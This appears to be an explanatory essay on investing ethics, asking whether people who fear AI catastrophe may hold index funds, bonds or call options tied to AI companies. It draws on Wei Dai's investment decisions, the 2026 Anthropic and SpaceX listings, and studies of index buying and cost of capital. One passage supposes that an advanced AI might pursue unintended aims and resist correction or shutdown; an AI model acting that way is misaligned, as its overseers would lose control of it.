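# Should people who think AI developers endanger humanity own index funds and derivatives that include them?

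## What is the objection to financing AI companies, and why does ordinary saving raise it?

Some people believe that the companies building advanced artificial intelligence are creating a serious risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, and they refuse to give those companies money. They can easily turn down a direct request for investment, but ordinary saving makes refusal harder. Pension plans and index funds (funds that hold every share on a published list) own large stakes in the companies that build AI, pay for it or make its chips, so a person who would never knowingly fund an AI developer may own part of several. Investors have faced the same difficulty over tobacco, weapons and fossil fuels. The dispute over AI is whether someone who thinks it wrong to fund these companies may still invest in them indirectly, through a fund or through a contract whose value follows the stock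 market.

### Wei Dai's two decisions

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who designed an early form of digital money and has long written about AI risk, has faced both situations. In 2021 Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI researchers had just founded, invited him to invest in its first funding round, which valued it at $1 billion. He declined. He mentioned the refusal publicly in 2023 and explained it more fully around the end of August 2025, when Anthropic was planning a round at a valuation of $170 billion and the refusal had cost him a large potential gain. He gave the fuller explanation while commenting on a paper by the philosopher Bostrom (2025). *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that companies with shareholders all over the world should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as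 people.

Wei Dai said he wanted to avoid contributing to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Much of his explanation concerned the signal that investing would send. He did not want to suggest that starting another AI laboratory was good for safety, or that he thought Anthropic's key people were likely to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited a number of people from the communities most worried about AI to invest, and it seemed to him that the company wanted their implicit endorsement. He also considered that it might want to be accountable to them. But the money was to go through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to pool investors' money, and the vehicle's manager would have held all the votes. He later added that he had not wanted to become personally involved in activities that he judged to raise the risk, or to have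 a conflict of interest that might bias his thinking and speech in Anthropic's favour. He says he does not regret the decision, partly because he finds it hard to identify recipients for the money who he can be confident would not do more harm than good.

Some years after the refusal, he proposed a way to gain from AI without funding it. He wanted to have resources in a future with AGI, in case property still mattered then and money could help him realise his values. He wrote that he would otherwise have invested directly in AI companies or their suppliers, but providing them with capital seemed wrong to him because he judged that their activities were causing existential risk. He called buying call options on the S&P 500, an index of about five hundred large American companies, "the most ethical (morally least risky) way" to insure himself. A call option pays its buyer if the index is above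 an agreed level, the strike, when the contract expires. Otherwise the buyer loses the price of the option.

The option he had in mind expired in December 2029 and had a strike of 10,000, far above the S&P 500 at the time. It cost $78 for each unit of the index, and a standard contract covers a hundred units, so the smallest order would have cost $7,800. If the index reached 20,000 by the expiry date, each unit would pay $10,000, about 128 times its price. He preferred the S&P 500 to a technology index because he was unsure that most of the value of AI would go to the technology giants, and he would have chosen a still broader index if one had offered options that ran to 2029.

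Wei Dai conceded that buying the calls probably does help to capitalise AI companies "a little bit", because demand for call options creates demand for the underlying shares. He guessed that the effect was relatively small but was not confident that he could estimate it.

### The judgement behind the refusal

People who regard AI developers as a catastrophic danger usually worry first about the systems the developers are trying to build. A system that surpasses people at planning, research and persuasion might pursue aims its makers did not intend, and they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. A system that does obey could still give a small group, or one government, more power than anyone has held before. Bostrom lists both existential catastrophe from misaligned or misused AI and an extreme concentration of power as dangers, and he expects the institutions that govern AI to come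 under great strain as its development speeds up. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic themselves signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Many technologists and venture capitalists reject this picture. Some think engineers will correct faults as they appear, and others think the gains in medicine and wealth far outweigh the dangers. A person who agrees with them has no reason to avoid AI shares on grounds of catastrophe. The moral problem arises only for an objector, someone who judges that AI developers pose a catastrophic risk and does not want to help them. The question is what the objector may own if that judgement is correct.

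### How savings are connected to companies

A company that needs money to build data centres can sell shares or bonds. A share is part-ownership of the company, usually with a vote and a claim on any profits it pays out. A bond is a loan that the company repays with interest. A company sells newly issued shares and bonds in the primary market, where the buyer's money goes to the company. The buyer is directly providing capital, which is what Anthropic asked Wei Dai to do.

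After a company issues shares, investors trade them among themselves in the secondary market, such as on a stock exchange. Someone who buys $1,000 of existing shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of the chips that train AI models, pays another investor, and Nvidia receives nothing from the sale.

It still has an interest in the price, because the price affects its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding a company. Suppose that investors expect a company to pay $10 a share every year, indefinitely. If they will pay $100 for the share, they are content with a return of 10 percent. If they will pay $125, they are content with 8 percent. For a constant yearly payment D and a price P, the return r is simply

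r = D / P

so a higher price means a lower cost of capital. At $125 the company can raise $1 billion by selling 8 million new shares, where at $100 it would have to sell 10 million and give away more of its future profits. A data centre that it expects to yield 9 percent a year is worth building when its capital costs 8 percent and is a losing project when its capital costs 10. Purchases in the secondary market can therefore help a company that never sees the money, provided that they move the price and that the price stays moved. How often that happens, and by how much, is a matter for measurement.

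Most small savers never choose individual shares. They hold index funds, often through an employer's pension plan, because these funds are cheap and spread risk across hundreds or thousands of companies. An index fund holds companies in proportion to their market value, regardless of what its manager thinks of them. If a company makes up 5 percent of the index's total value, 5 cents of each dollar a saver invests goes into its shares. When AI shares rise faster than the rest, they become a larger part of the fund, even if the saver buys nothing new.

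That portion is now large. On one recent count, developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) and the companies that supply their hardware and infrastructure made up nearly 30 percent of Vanguard's S&P 500 fund. The portion is smaller in a fund that covers the whole world. American companies make up roughly three fifths of such a fund, so the same AI companies would make up about 18 percent of it. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips, and ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines for making them, bring the total to about a fifth. These figures are rough and depend on which companies are counted. Including electricity suppliers would raise them, while counting only companies that train frontier models would lower them a good deal. The funds also don't hold every developer. Anthropic had no shares on an exchange when Wei Dai told the story of his refusal,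 and a saver's connection to it ran through large shareholders such as Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Bostrom considers this spread of ownership an advantage of his proposal. He argues that large parts of the world's population could share in the profits and control of AGI by buying shares themselves or through pension funds, index funds and government investment funds. He calls the present arrangement an imperfect approximation of that model. The objector sees the same pension fund as holding a stake in a dangerous enterprise, which the saver may never have chosen.

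Savers can also hold an interest in these companies through derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In a future, two parties agree to trade at a set price on a later date. In an option, one party pays for the right to make such a trade and may let it lapse. These contracts are often settled in cash, as S&P 500 options are. The holder of a derivative on an index owns no shares, has no votes and gives the companies no money. But the seller often buys shares to protect against having to pay out, which is why Wei Dai expected his call options to have some effect. Traded shares, index funds and derivatives all offer indirect exposure, meaning that the saver gains or loses with AI companies without giving them money.

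### The objector's argument

Wei Dai did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but an objector who agrees with both of his decisions could put it like this:

1. The development of frontier AI, as companies now conduct it, carries a grave risk of catastrophe.
2. Providing capital to AI companies advances that development.
3. It is wrong to advance an activity that gravely endangers everyone, unless some weightier reason justifies doing so.
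4. Indirect exposure provides AI companies with little or no capital.
5. Therefore an objector should refuse to fund AI companies but may hold index funds and derivatives that include them.

Capital seems obviously to advance AI development when it goes to a young company that has little besides its investors' money, though people who invested in Anthropic reply that others would have supplied the funds. The claim is weaker for the large companies that fill an index. Microsoft also sells office software and Amazon also runs warehouses, so a dollar that reaches either may go to something other than AI. An objector who wants to avoid both companies has to say how much of the extra money goes to data centres and model training.

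People who fear AI disagree about whether the wrongness of advancing it depends on how directly someone does so. Some hold that a person may help indirectly whenever the benefits outweigh the harms, but may help directly only when the benefits clearly outweigh them. Others reply that directness doesn't matter in itself and that only the size of the contribution does. If they are right, investing in an index fund is better than investing in a private funding round only to the extent that it contributes less, and a billionaire's purchase of listed shares could be worse than a small investment in a start-up.

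It also matters a good deal whether indirect exposure provides AI companies with no capital or a little. Its consequences are a concern only if it provides some, but even a very small push, multiplied by a very large loss, need not be negligible. Wei Dai's concession about the calls suggests he thinks the amount is small but real. He can argue in his defence that demand for index options spreads across all the companies in the index rather than favouring AI companies.

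Even if an objector accepts every premise, the conclusion follows only if nothing besides supplying capital could make the holding wrong.

### Harm, participation and profit

Someone may object to a holding because it causes harm. To test this, we can ask whether AI companies would have less money, or develop their systems more slowly, if this person had not bought it. Wei Dai's concern about signals is also about causing harm, although it has little to do with finance. If his name on the list of investors had made Anthropic look safer to potential recruits or other funders, he would have helped the company even if his money had made no difference.

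Another objection is that shareholders, as part-owners, take part in what a company does. On this view, a person can share the blame for a wrong by joining in it, even if it would have happened in the same way without them. Wei Dai's wish not to be personally involved is closest to this objection. Philosophers disagree about whether participation that changes nothing can make someone complicit.

The objection may instead be to profiting. Some people think it is wrong to grow rich from an activity that endangers others, even if someone else financed it. Wei Dai raised a related concern in a comment on Bostrom's paper. For reasons of fairness and incentives, he found it hard to accept that founders and early investors who had increased existential risk should receive extraordinary returns or extra influence over the future.

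These grounds can pull apart when an objector applies them to a single holding.

| Holding | Causing harm | Taking part | Profiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in a developer's private round | The company receives the money | The investor becomes a part-owner by choice | Gains if the developer succeeds |
| Index fund that buys on the exchange | Any effect runs through share prices | The saver has a small stake; the manager usually votes | Gains with the whole market, AI companies included |
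| Far out-of-the-money call on an index | Any effect runs through the seller's own share purchases | The buyer owns no shares | Gains only in a very large boom |

Someone who objects only to causing harm has little reason to worry about the index fund or the call, if their effects on prices are as small as Wei Dai supposed. Someone who objects to taking part has a reason to prefer the call, since its holder owns no part of the companies. But someone who objects to profiting may find the call more troubling. The index fund pays a return in ordinary years, from supermarkets and insurers as well as from Nvidia, whereas the call pays only if share prices rise sharply, and Wei Dai wanted it for the case in which AI caused the rise.

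## When does an investor's money reach an AI company?

An AI company receives an investor's money only if it is the seller, so the ordinary ways of investing can be ranked by how much of each $1,000 the company receives.

| Way of investing | Who receives the money | What the company has to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding round | The company | All of it |
| First public offering | The company, and any existing owners who sell alongside it | Most of it, after bankers' fees |
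| Later sale of new shares | The company | All of it, after fees |
| New bond | The company | All of it, to repay with interest |
| Purchase on an exchange | Another investor | Nothing |
| Index fund | Whoever sells shares to the fund, usually on an exchange | Usually nothing |

Most small savers use only the last two, which seems to support the objector's claim that indirect exposure gives AI companies little or no capital. But investors may pay more for shares in a public offering if they expect index funds to buy those shares later, and companies pay many of their staff in shares that index funds end up holding.

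### The dispute over early private money

In a private round, a company sells shares to a limited group of investors, and if one declines, it may offer the place to someone else. Readers argued over this point in the comments on Wei Dai's account of declining to invest in Anthropic. One told him that he could have invested and said publicly that he was not endorsing the company. In that reader's view, Dai's money would have been trivial beside Anthropic's other funding, the founders would have grown just as rich, and hardly any other investor would have taken his choice into account.

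Another reader thought this was wrong. Many investors want to fund Anthropic now, but its early backers were much harder to replace. This reader argued that most of the early staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to approve of the company, so that approval accounted for much of its value, and more investment from such people would have added to it. An investor would also have found it hard to criticise Anthropic in public, because companies tend to shut critics out of later funding rounds and hint that investors should keep quiet. The investor would also have had a lot to lose from any regulation that hurt Anthropic. The reader accepted that a few investors, who took steps against these problems, may have made the right choice.

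The first reader was mostly talking about the money an investor supplies, and the second about the endorsement that investing implies. Neither offered evidence of how many people had turned Anthropic down, or of why its first employees joined, so the dispute rests on their impressions. Whether the money made a difference depends on whether the round was short of willing buyers. The argument about endorsement could hold even if it was not, but it applies only to private rounds, since nobody infers from a colleague's pension plan that the colleague trusts Anthropic's management.

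In the same discussion, someone suggested that governments could carry out Bostrom's plan for worldwide ownership without giving the companies cash or moving the share price. They would buy only shares that already trade on efficient markets and stay out of public offerings. Many people who save through index funds could defend their investments with the same argument, but two very large listings in 2026 made that harder.

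### The listings of Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Anthropic sold about 956.4 million new shares at $83 each and received about $79.4 billion before fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold about 23.6 million more shares in the offering and received roughly $2 billion. About $976 of every $1,000 that investors spent in the offering therefore went to Anthropic. The company said it would use the money for operating expenses, computing and infrastructure, hiring and keeping staff, and the taxes due on employees' share awards, and might also buy other companies.

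Seven technology companies separately agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the same price, generally without voting rights. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and TSMC's investment arm $500 million. Some of this money was already committed, since Google's purchase reduced what it still owed under an earlier agreement and AMD's counted towards an earlier commitment. Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion from the two sales together, after fees and expenses.

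Investors ordered more shares than Anthropic had to sell, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). If one investor had withdrawn a $1,000 order, someone else would probably have bought those shares. But the orders also influenced the terms. A week earlier, Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, for at most $64.4 billion. It ended up selling 980 million at $83, raising about $17 billion more than that maximum. Without the $1,000 order, the company might have got a slightly lower price or sold slightly fewer shares.

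The shares began trading on the exchange later that day at $111.50 and closed at about $97. Someone who bought at the close paid $14 a share more than the investors in the offering had, and none of the purchase price went to Anthropic.

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the Grok AI models, had listed in June. It initially raised $75 billion, which rose to $85.7 billion after its bankers used their right to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's offering was therefore the largest only by the initial amount raised. An objector would have to discount the SpaceX figure, since the company can also spend the money on rockets and satellites.

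### Do index funds only buy second-hand?

Index funds copy lists written by firms called index providers. These providers generally used to wait weeks or months before adding a newly listed company, so that its price could settle. In 2026 several of them shortened the wait for very large companies. MoneySense's *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?* describes the changes and gives the dates on which SpaceX entered each index.

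| Index | Rule for very large new listings | SpaceX, listed 12 June | Anthropic, listed 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI global indexes | Entry after 10 trading days, under rules older than 2026 | 29 June | Close of 30 November |
| FTSE All-World | Fast entry | 22 June | 21 December |
| Russell 1000 | Entry after 5 trading days, since May 2026 | 29 June | Expected after the close on 11 December |
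| Nasdaq-100 | Entry after 15 trading days, since May 2026 | 7 July | 21 December |
| S&P 500 | 12 months of trading, at least 10 percent of shares available to the public, and recent profits | Excluded | Excluded until at least November 2027 |

The MSCI and FTSE dates for Anthropic come from Asianet Newsable, and the Nasdaq-100 date comes from Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). MSCI could add Anthropic before its tenth trading day because the date coincided with a regular review. The Russell and Nasdaq dates are later than SpaceX's example would suggest because Anthropic listed close to those indexes' scheduled December reviews, as Business Standard explained.

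In June, S&P Dow Jones Indices rejected an exception for giant listings to the S&P 500's rules, so Anthropic must wait a year and report profits before it can join the index. SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's prospectus showed a net loss of $42 billion for that year and $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. S&P did relax its rules for an index of the whole American market, which MoneySense expected Anthropic to enter much sooner.

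The amount that index funds must buy depends on the free float, the portion of a company's shares that the public can trade. Only about 6 percent of Anthropic's shares were on offer. Most indexes count only the free float when setting a company's weight, but Nasdaq's new rule counts three times the float, up to the company's full value. *Mega IPOs and Index Rule Changes* (Culp, Chang and Guldenschuh, 2026) gives the example of a $100 billion company with a 5 percent float, which Nasdaq would count as worth $15 billion and S&P or Russell as worth $5 billion. A Nasdaq-100 fund therefore buys more of a newly listed AI company than it would if Nasdaq counted only the float.

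Before Anthropic's listing, Intropic, a London firm that analyses index changes, estimated that index funds would need to buy about 28 percent of the shares on offer, or roughly $19 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026). Another report put Intropic's figure at 29 percent, and the bank Berenberg expected more than $19 billion of purchases in the first month. Intropic made the first estimate before Anthropic enlarged the sale, and $19 billion is about 23 percent of the $81.3 billion the offering raised. Forecasts for funds that track the Nasdaq-100 differed more. JPMorgan expected them to buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic shares, according to CNA's *Anthropic seen joining Nasdaq 100 in annual reshuffle, J.P. Morgan says*, while Inquisitr reported market estimates of about $6 billion.

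All these purchases come after the offering, and in that sense the funds buy second-hand. But traders know roughly how much the funds must buy and when, so they can order shares in the offering or buy them in the first days of trading, then sell them to the funds. Carsten Hesse, who heads Berenberg's work on index changes, said of SpaceX's listing that "people are buying early." Index funds and retail investors took nearly half of the shares that SpaceX sold, alongside fund managers buying in anticipation of that demand. The shares also jumped on the third day, when options on them began trading and speculators bought shares as a hedge.

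If traders place larger orders in the offering because they expect to resell to index funds, the company can charge more. For Anthropic, each 1 percent added to the offer price was worth about $800 million. Nobody has measured how much of the price came from expected index buying, and demand for AI shares was strong anyway. The available evidence suggests traders keep a good part of the gain. Culp and colleagues summarise a study by Murray and Sammon, which looked at IPOs that a family of American indexes admitted quickly. The shares returned about 5 percent more than expected around the time they joined the index, and most of that gain faded within weeks. The companies had already sold their shares by then, so index savers paid the extra money to traders and other sellers. The study also found that the prospect of quick entry can lead companies to change how many shares they offer and when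 insiders may sell, so companies evidently see some benefit in quick entry.

The timing of an index saver's contribution matters to an objector. Money already in Nasdaq-100 or world funds in November was part of the demand that traders could count on, even though those savers never ordered a share. Money added later could not change the price of an offering that had closed, but it increases the index money that traders will count on when the next AI company lists.

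Index funds also keep buying a company's shares after it first enters the index. Early investors and employees usually cannot sell their shares for some months after a listing, a restriction known as a lock-up. As lock-ups end, the free float grows and the funds must buy more. Morningstar, the index provider, expects the end of lock-ups to affect its indexes more than the first inclusion of very large companies (*The Impact of Mega-IPOs on the CRSP Market Indexes*, 2026). When insiders sell these shares, the money goes to them and not to the company. This may reassure someone who objects mainly to funding AI, but it is less comfortable for anyone who shares Wei Dai's dislike of large rewards for founders and early investors.

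### Later share sales and bonds

A listed company can raise more money by selling new shares or bonds. In autumn 2026 Oracle, a software company that builds data centres for AI developers, sold about $9.9 billion of shares and $10 billion of bonds on the same day, according to newmoney's *Νέος πυρετός δανεισμού από τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς για την AI* (2026). A listed company sells new shares at or a little below the market price, so earlier trading on the exchange directly affects the price it gets.

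Most of the largest AI spenders have raised new money mainly by borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold more than $370.7 billion of bonds between January and 4 November 2026, about a fifth of all bonds issued by financially sound American companies in that period, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Goldman Sachs expected such companies to pay for about 35 percent of their capital spending with bonds in 2027, roughly the same share as in 2026. Counts that include more borrowers and more kinds of debt are much higher. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives both that estimate and a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion.

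Objectors who think only about shares may overlook bond funds, which can lend money to AI companies. Share index funds mostly buy from other investors, but a bond fund has to keep replacing bonds as they mature, often with new ones bought from the borrower. A cautious saver who moves money from a share fund to a corporate bond fund may therefore end up lending to Alphabet or Oracle, which can spend the loan directly on a data centre.

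Lenders can also charge AI companies more to borrow. Newmoney reported that the average interest premium that financially sound technology companies paid over government bonds rose from 0.76 percentage points at the end of 2025 to 1.08 in autumn 2026. On $25 billion, the amount Microsoft borrowed in one bond sale, the increase would add about $80 million a year in interest. The companies kept borrowing, partly because interest rates in general had fallen since September.

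### Who sells when index funds buy?

So far, this section has described the seller on the exchange only as "another investor". Over about twenty years, index funds went from owning about 2 percent of the American stock market to owning nearly 20 percent. Sammon and Shim (2024), in *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?*, examined who sold them the shares.

They took every company in at least one major American index from 2002 to 2021 and recorded, for each quarter, how many of its shares each type of investor had gained or lost. They treated the company as one of the groups, because its number of shares rises when it issues new ones and falls when it buys them back. For each group they then estimated

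change in the group's holding = a + b × change in index funds' holding

with both changes expressed as a percentage of the company's shares. A negative b means that the group tends to sell when index funds buy. Since every share bought is a share sold, the values of b for all the other groups must add up to −1.

When index funds bought an extra 1 percent of a company's shares, the company on average supplied an extra 0.64 percent, more than any other group did. In quarters when index funds were net buyers, it supplied 0.95 percent, almost one share for each share the funds bought. Most large institutions did not sell to the index funds, and tended to buy when the funds bought.

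The causation could also run the other way, because an index fund has to buy more of a company that issues more shares. Sammon and Shim dealt with this by looking at the other companies in the same fund. When those do well, savers put more money into the fund, which then buys more of everything it holds, including companies that did not contribute to the good performance. The companies' response to these purchases was 0.86 to 0.88 percent for each 1 percent, so they do seem to respond to the buying itself.

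Very little of this came from companies selling new shares for cash. More than 80 percent came from a category that appears to consist mostly of shares given to employees as pay. In the Rational Reminder podcast episode *How are Passive Investors Affecting the Stock Market?*, Sammon gave the example of a friend at Google who had been granted options years before. Index buying pushes up the price and she decides to exercise her options, which adds Google shares to the market without any new decision by Google. If she sells them, the fund's money goes to her. Google benefits because it was able to pay her partly in shares, where it might otherwise have needed cash. Sammon and Shim describe this as an indirect flow of capital from index investors to companies.

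The result applies less clearly to the companies an objector worries about, because it describes an average in which a small manufacturer counts as much as Apple. In dollar terms, American companies bought back more shares than they issued over the period, so index funds cannot on balance have got their shares from companies. BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate America Is Cashing In on Trillion Dollar Index Boom* (2024) likewise contrasts the average company, which has been selling shares, with Apple and Meta, which are known for large buybacks. Sammon and Shim still found that companies responded more than any other group to additional index buying, even when they gave larger companies more weight. A company that buys back fewer shares because index funds are buying keeps cash it would otherwise have paid out, and it can spend that cash on data centres as easily as money from a new share sale.

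Zhang estimated in *Flow-Driven Corporate Finance* that after investors put an extra $1 into a company's shares, the company issued about 1 cent of shares at once and 24 cents in total over two years. An inflow of 1 percent was followed by a 0.19 percent increase in the company's investment. Companies responded more strongly to money coming in than to money going out. If that holds for AI companies, an objector who sells shares will reduce the companies' issuance by less than buying the same amount would raise it.

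### Why a company that sells no shares still cares about its price

A higher share price lets a company pay staff with fewer shares. To award an engineer $300,000 of stock, it needs 3,000 shares at $100 each but only 2,400 at $125. Existing owners then give up less of the company, or the company can offer larger awards to attract scarce AI researchers. The advantage is limited because, when the awards fall due, a company may withhold some of the shares and pay the employee's tax in cash, and a higher share price makes that tax bill larger.

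A company that buys a start-up with its own shares also gives up fewer of them when they are worth more. Lenders may offer better terms to a company whose shares are valuable, since it could sell some to repay its debts and its owners would lose a great deal before the lenders lost anything. All three advantages depend on the share price staying up. The next section considers how far one purchase moves the price and for how long.

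Unlike a share sale, a buyback moves cash from a company to its shareholders, and at a higher share price the same cash buys back fewer shares. *The Impact of U.S. Stock Buybacks* (Haghani and White, 2025) cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion in buybacks by American companies for 2025, equal to 2 to 3 percent of the value of the American stock market and much more than the companies issued through offerings and staff options. In most years, then, shareholders as a group receive cash from listed companies instead of supplying it.

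The companies spending most on AI were raising large sums in 2026. Anthropic's offering and private placement, SpaceX's offering and Oracle's share sale together raised about $200 billion, and the five large borrowers' bond sales raised nearly twice that. The argument that the stock market takes no money from savers may be right about an established company that is buying back its shares and wrong about a new AI developer that has just sold $79 billion in shares.

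### Following $1,000 into three funds

Suppose that three savers each put $1,000 into an index fund at the end of 2026.

The first investor chooses an S&P 500 fund. On the count given earlier, nearly $300 of the $1,000 goes into AI developers and the companies that supply their hardware and infrastructure. Those companies receive nothing at the time of purchase. If Zhang's ratio applied to them, they would issue about $70 more in shares over the following two years, perhaps much of it to their staff. That estimate is probably too high for companies with large buybacks. None of the money buys shares in Anthropic or SpaceX, but the fund owns Alphabet and Nvidia, which each agreed in November to put $10 billion into Anthropic.

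A saver in a Nasdaq-100 fund also owns some of the newly listed companies. SpaceX made up 2.9 percent of the index on 10 November, or $29 of the saver's $1,000. Anthropic joins the index on 21 December. Products that track the index hold more than $800 billion, and the two forecasts of their Anthropic purchases are $6 billion and $12.7 billion. If the forecasts are right, between $7.50 and $16 of the saver's money will go into Anthropic. The fund will probably buy the shares from traders who bought in or soon after the offering, and from employees whom Anthropic allowed to sell early.

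The third saver's world fund puts about $200 of the $1,000 into AI companies, counting TSMC and ASML. Funds that follow MSCI's world index have held Anthropic since the end of November, and those that follow FTSE's add it on 21 December. These indexes count only the shares that the public can trade. The shares sold in Anthropic's offering were worth about $95 billion at the first day's closing price, so if all the shares in a world index are worth about $100 trillion, roughly $1 of the saver's $1,000 goes into Anthropic. That amount will grow as lock-ups end and the fund buys more shares from Anthropic's early investors and staff.

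## How much does one purchase lower a company's cost of capital?

Many economists think one saver's purchase on an exchange barely moves the share price, and if so, it does almost nothing for the company. Others have measured price effects many times larger than the usual theory predicts.

### The argument that the effect is zero

Suppose analysts at several large investment funds estimate that an AI company's shares are worth about $100 each. If savers who have not studied the company buy enough shares to push the price to $101, the funds sell until it is back near $100. If objectors sell and the price drops to $99, the funds buy until it recovers. The price depends on what the funds expect the company to earn, and an objector's moral opinion does not change that expectation. One reader suggested in *Ethical AI investments?*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried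 about AI write, that someone who buys $1 of Microsoft shares may just be handing $1 to professional investors like these funds.

Index fund purchases help test the argument, because the funds have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index, whatever its prospects. Halstead (2019), then head of applied research at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, said that joining the S&P 500 raises a share's price but that the increase probably disappears within about six months. Carpendale, in a review for Animal Ask, which advises animal charities, cites a study by Patel and Welsh in which the gain had almost disappeared after six months. He also quotes an earlier review that found economists divided about the longer-term effect. Some think other investors offset it completely, some think they offset more than half of it, and some think a substantial part may last.

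It is hard to show that an effect on share prices has completely disappeared, because a small permanent effect would be hard to detect. Carpendale describes a study by Dordi and Weber of 24 announcements that investors were selling fossil fuel shares. The announcements lowered the share prices of 200 fossil fuel companies, but Dordi and Weber could not judge the effect beyond ten days because too much else was moving the prices.

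### Why professionals want a discount

The professionals in this argument will buy any number of shares at the price they think is right. Real investors dislike risk, and a second LessWrong discussion, *I don't get the divestment argument*, shows why that matters. Suppose 25 investors each own four of a company's 100 shares. Each additional share makes an investor more dependent on the company, so it is worth a little less to them than the one before.

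The discussion gives no prices, so suppose that each of the 25 investors values a first share at $99, a second at $98, a third at $97 and a fourth at $96. The market price is then $96. One investor, Alice, decides on moral grounds to sell her four shares. The other 24 already own four each and value a fifth at only $95, so they will not buy at $96. If investors can divide shares into small fractions, those 24 will end up with about 4.17 shares each, and the price will fall by about 17 cents.

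A real company has far more than 25 shareholders. With 2,500 investors and 10,000 shares, the price falls by only about 0.16 cents when Alice sells her four shares. But that fall applies to a hundred times as many shares, so the company's total value drops by about $16, almost the same as before. Alice sold $384 of shares in both cases, so the company lost about 4 cents of market value for each dollar she sold, however many other investors there were.

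The amount depends on the $1 steps, which are invented, but the example shows that a small sale can have an effect even if nobody can see it in the share price. Economists measure this effect with the price multiplier, which is the change in a company's total market value for each dollar of its shares that someone buys or sells. If the professionals always trade the price back to where it was, the multiplier is zero.

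According to the discussion, the effect would be close to zero if some large investors did not mind risk, or if many small investors did not yet own the company, because those investors could buy Alice's shares with hardly any discount.

### A formula for the discount

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, turned this reasoning into a formula for the effect of a whole group of investors refusing to hold certain companies. The increase in those companies' cost of capital is approximately

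Δr = m × (A / B) × s × (1 − ρ²)

Here m is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors demand from shares over safe government bonds. A is the wealth of the investors who abstain, and B is the wealth of everyone else. The abstainers' targets make up a share s of the whole market, and ρ is the correlation between the targets' returns and those of the rest of the market. A correlation of 1 means the two always move together.

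The last factor, 1 − ρ², measures how much of the movement in the targeted shares an investor could not reproduce by owning other shares. If the targeted shares move almost identically to the rest, the remaining investors hardly care which they own, so a tiny discount persuades them to take the shares that others refuse. If the targeted shares move differently, holding too many of them adds risk, and investors want a larger discount to accept it.

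Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that socially conscious investors held less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies. They found that those companies' returns were very highly correlated with the returns of the others. In their main calculation, the cost of capital rose by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, so a company whose investors had wanted 8 percent would now have to offer 8.0044 percent. With a conventional risk premium of 6 percent, their result implies a correlation of about 0.925.

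Nobody has published the same calculation for AI companies. The targeted share is nearly 30 percent, the portion of the S&P 500 made up of developers and their hardware and infrastructure suppliers. The correlation may be lower than for Berk and van Binsbergen's companies, since AI shares often move on news that matters less to supermarkets and insurers, so the table also includes a guess of 0.8. The table keeps their 2 percent for abstainers, which is surely far too high for people who refuse to own AI companies and therefore overstates the effect.

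| | Berk and van Binsbergen | AI companies, same correlation | AI companies, lower correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk premium | 6% (assumed) | 6% | 6% |
| Abstainers' share of wealth | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Targeted share of the market | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Correlation with other companies | 0.925 (implied) | 0.925 | 0.8 |
| Rise in cost of capital | 0.44 basis points | 0.5 basis points | 1.3 basis points |

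Even the largest of these figures would hardly affect what a company builds. A data centre that yields 9 percent is worth building whether capital costs 8 percent or 8.013 percent. If AI objectors hold one dollar in every ten thousand, which is probably more accurate, the effect is less than a hundredth of a basis point.

The formula also gives a price multiplier. If a company pays a constant amount each year and investors want a return of 8 percent, a rise of 1.3 basis points in that return lowers its share price by about 0.17 percent. Dividing the lost market value by the money the abstainers withhold gives a multiplier of about 8 cents per dollar, or 3 cents with the higher correlation. A company whose profits lie mostly in the future would lose more, because its price is more sensitive to the return investors demand.

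### How many investors would have to abstain?

Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that abstainers would need to make up more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect on the cost of capital. With their inputs, the formula gives a rise of about 0.9 percentage points at 80 percent, enough to make a marginal data centre unprofitable.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, built an earlier model with the same mechanism. When some investors refuse to hold polluting companies, fewer investors share the risk, so share prices fall and the cost of capital rises. With realistic values, more than 20 percent of investors had to abstain before any polluting company found it worthwhile to clean up, and at the time such investors held at most 10 percent of funds. This threshold is much lower than Berk and van Binsbergen's 80 percent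 because it marks when the first company would change its behaviour, not when the cost of capital would change materially. Amazon could respond to such pressure by investing less in AI, but Anthropic could not abandon AI and keep its business.

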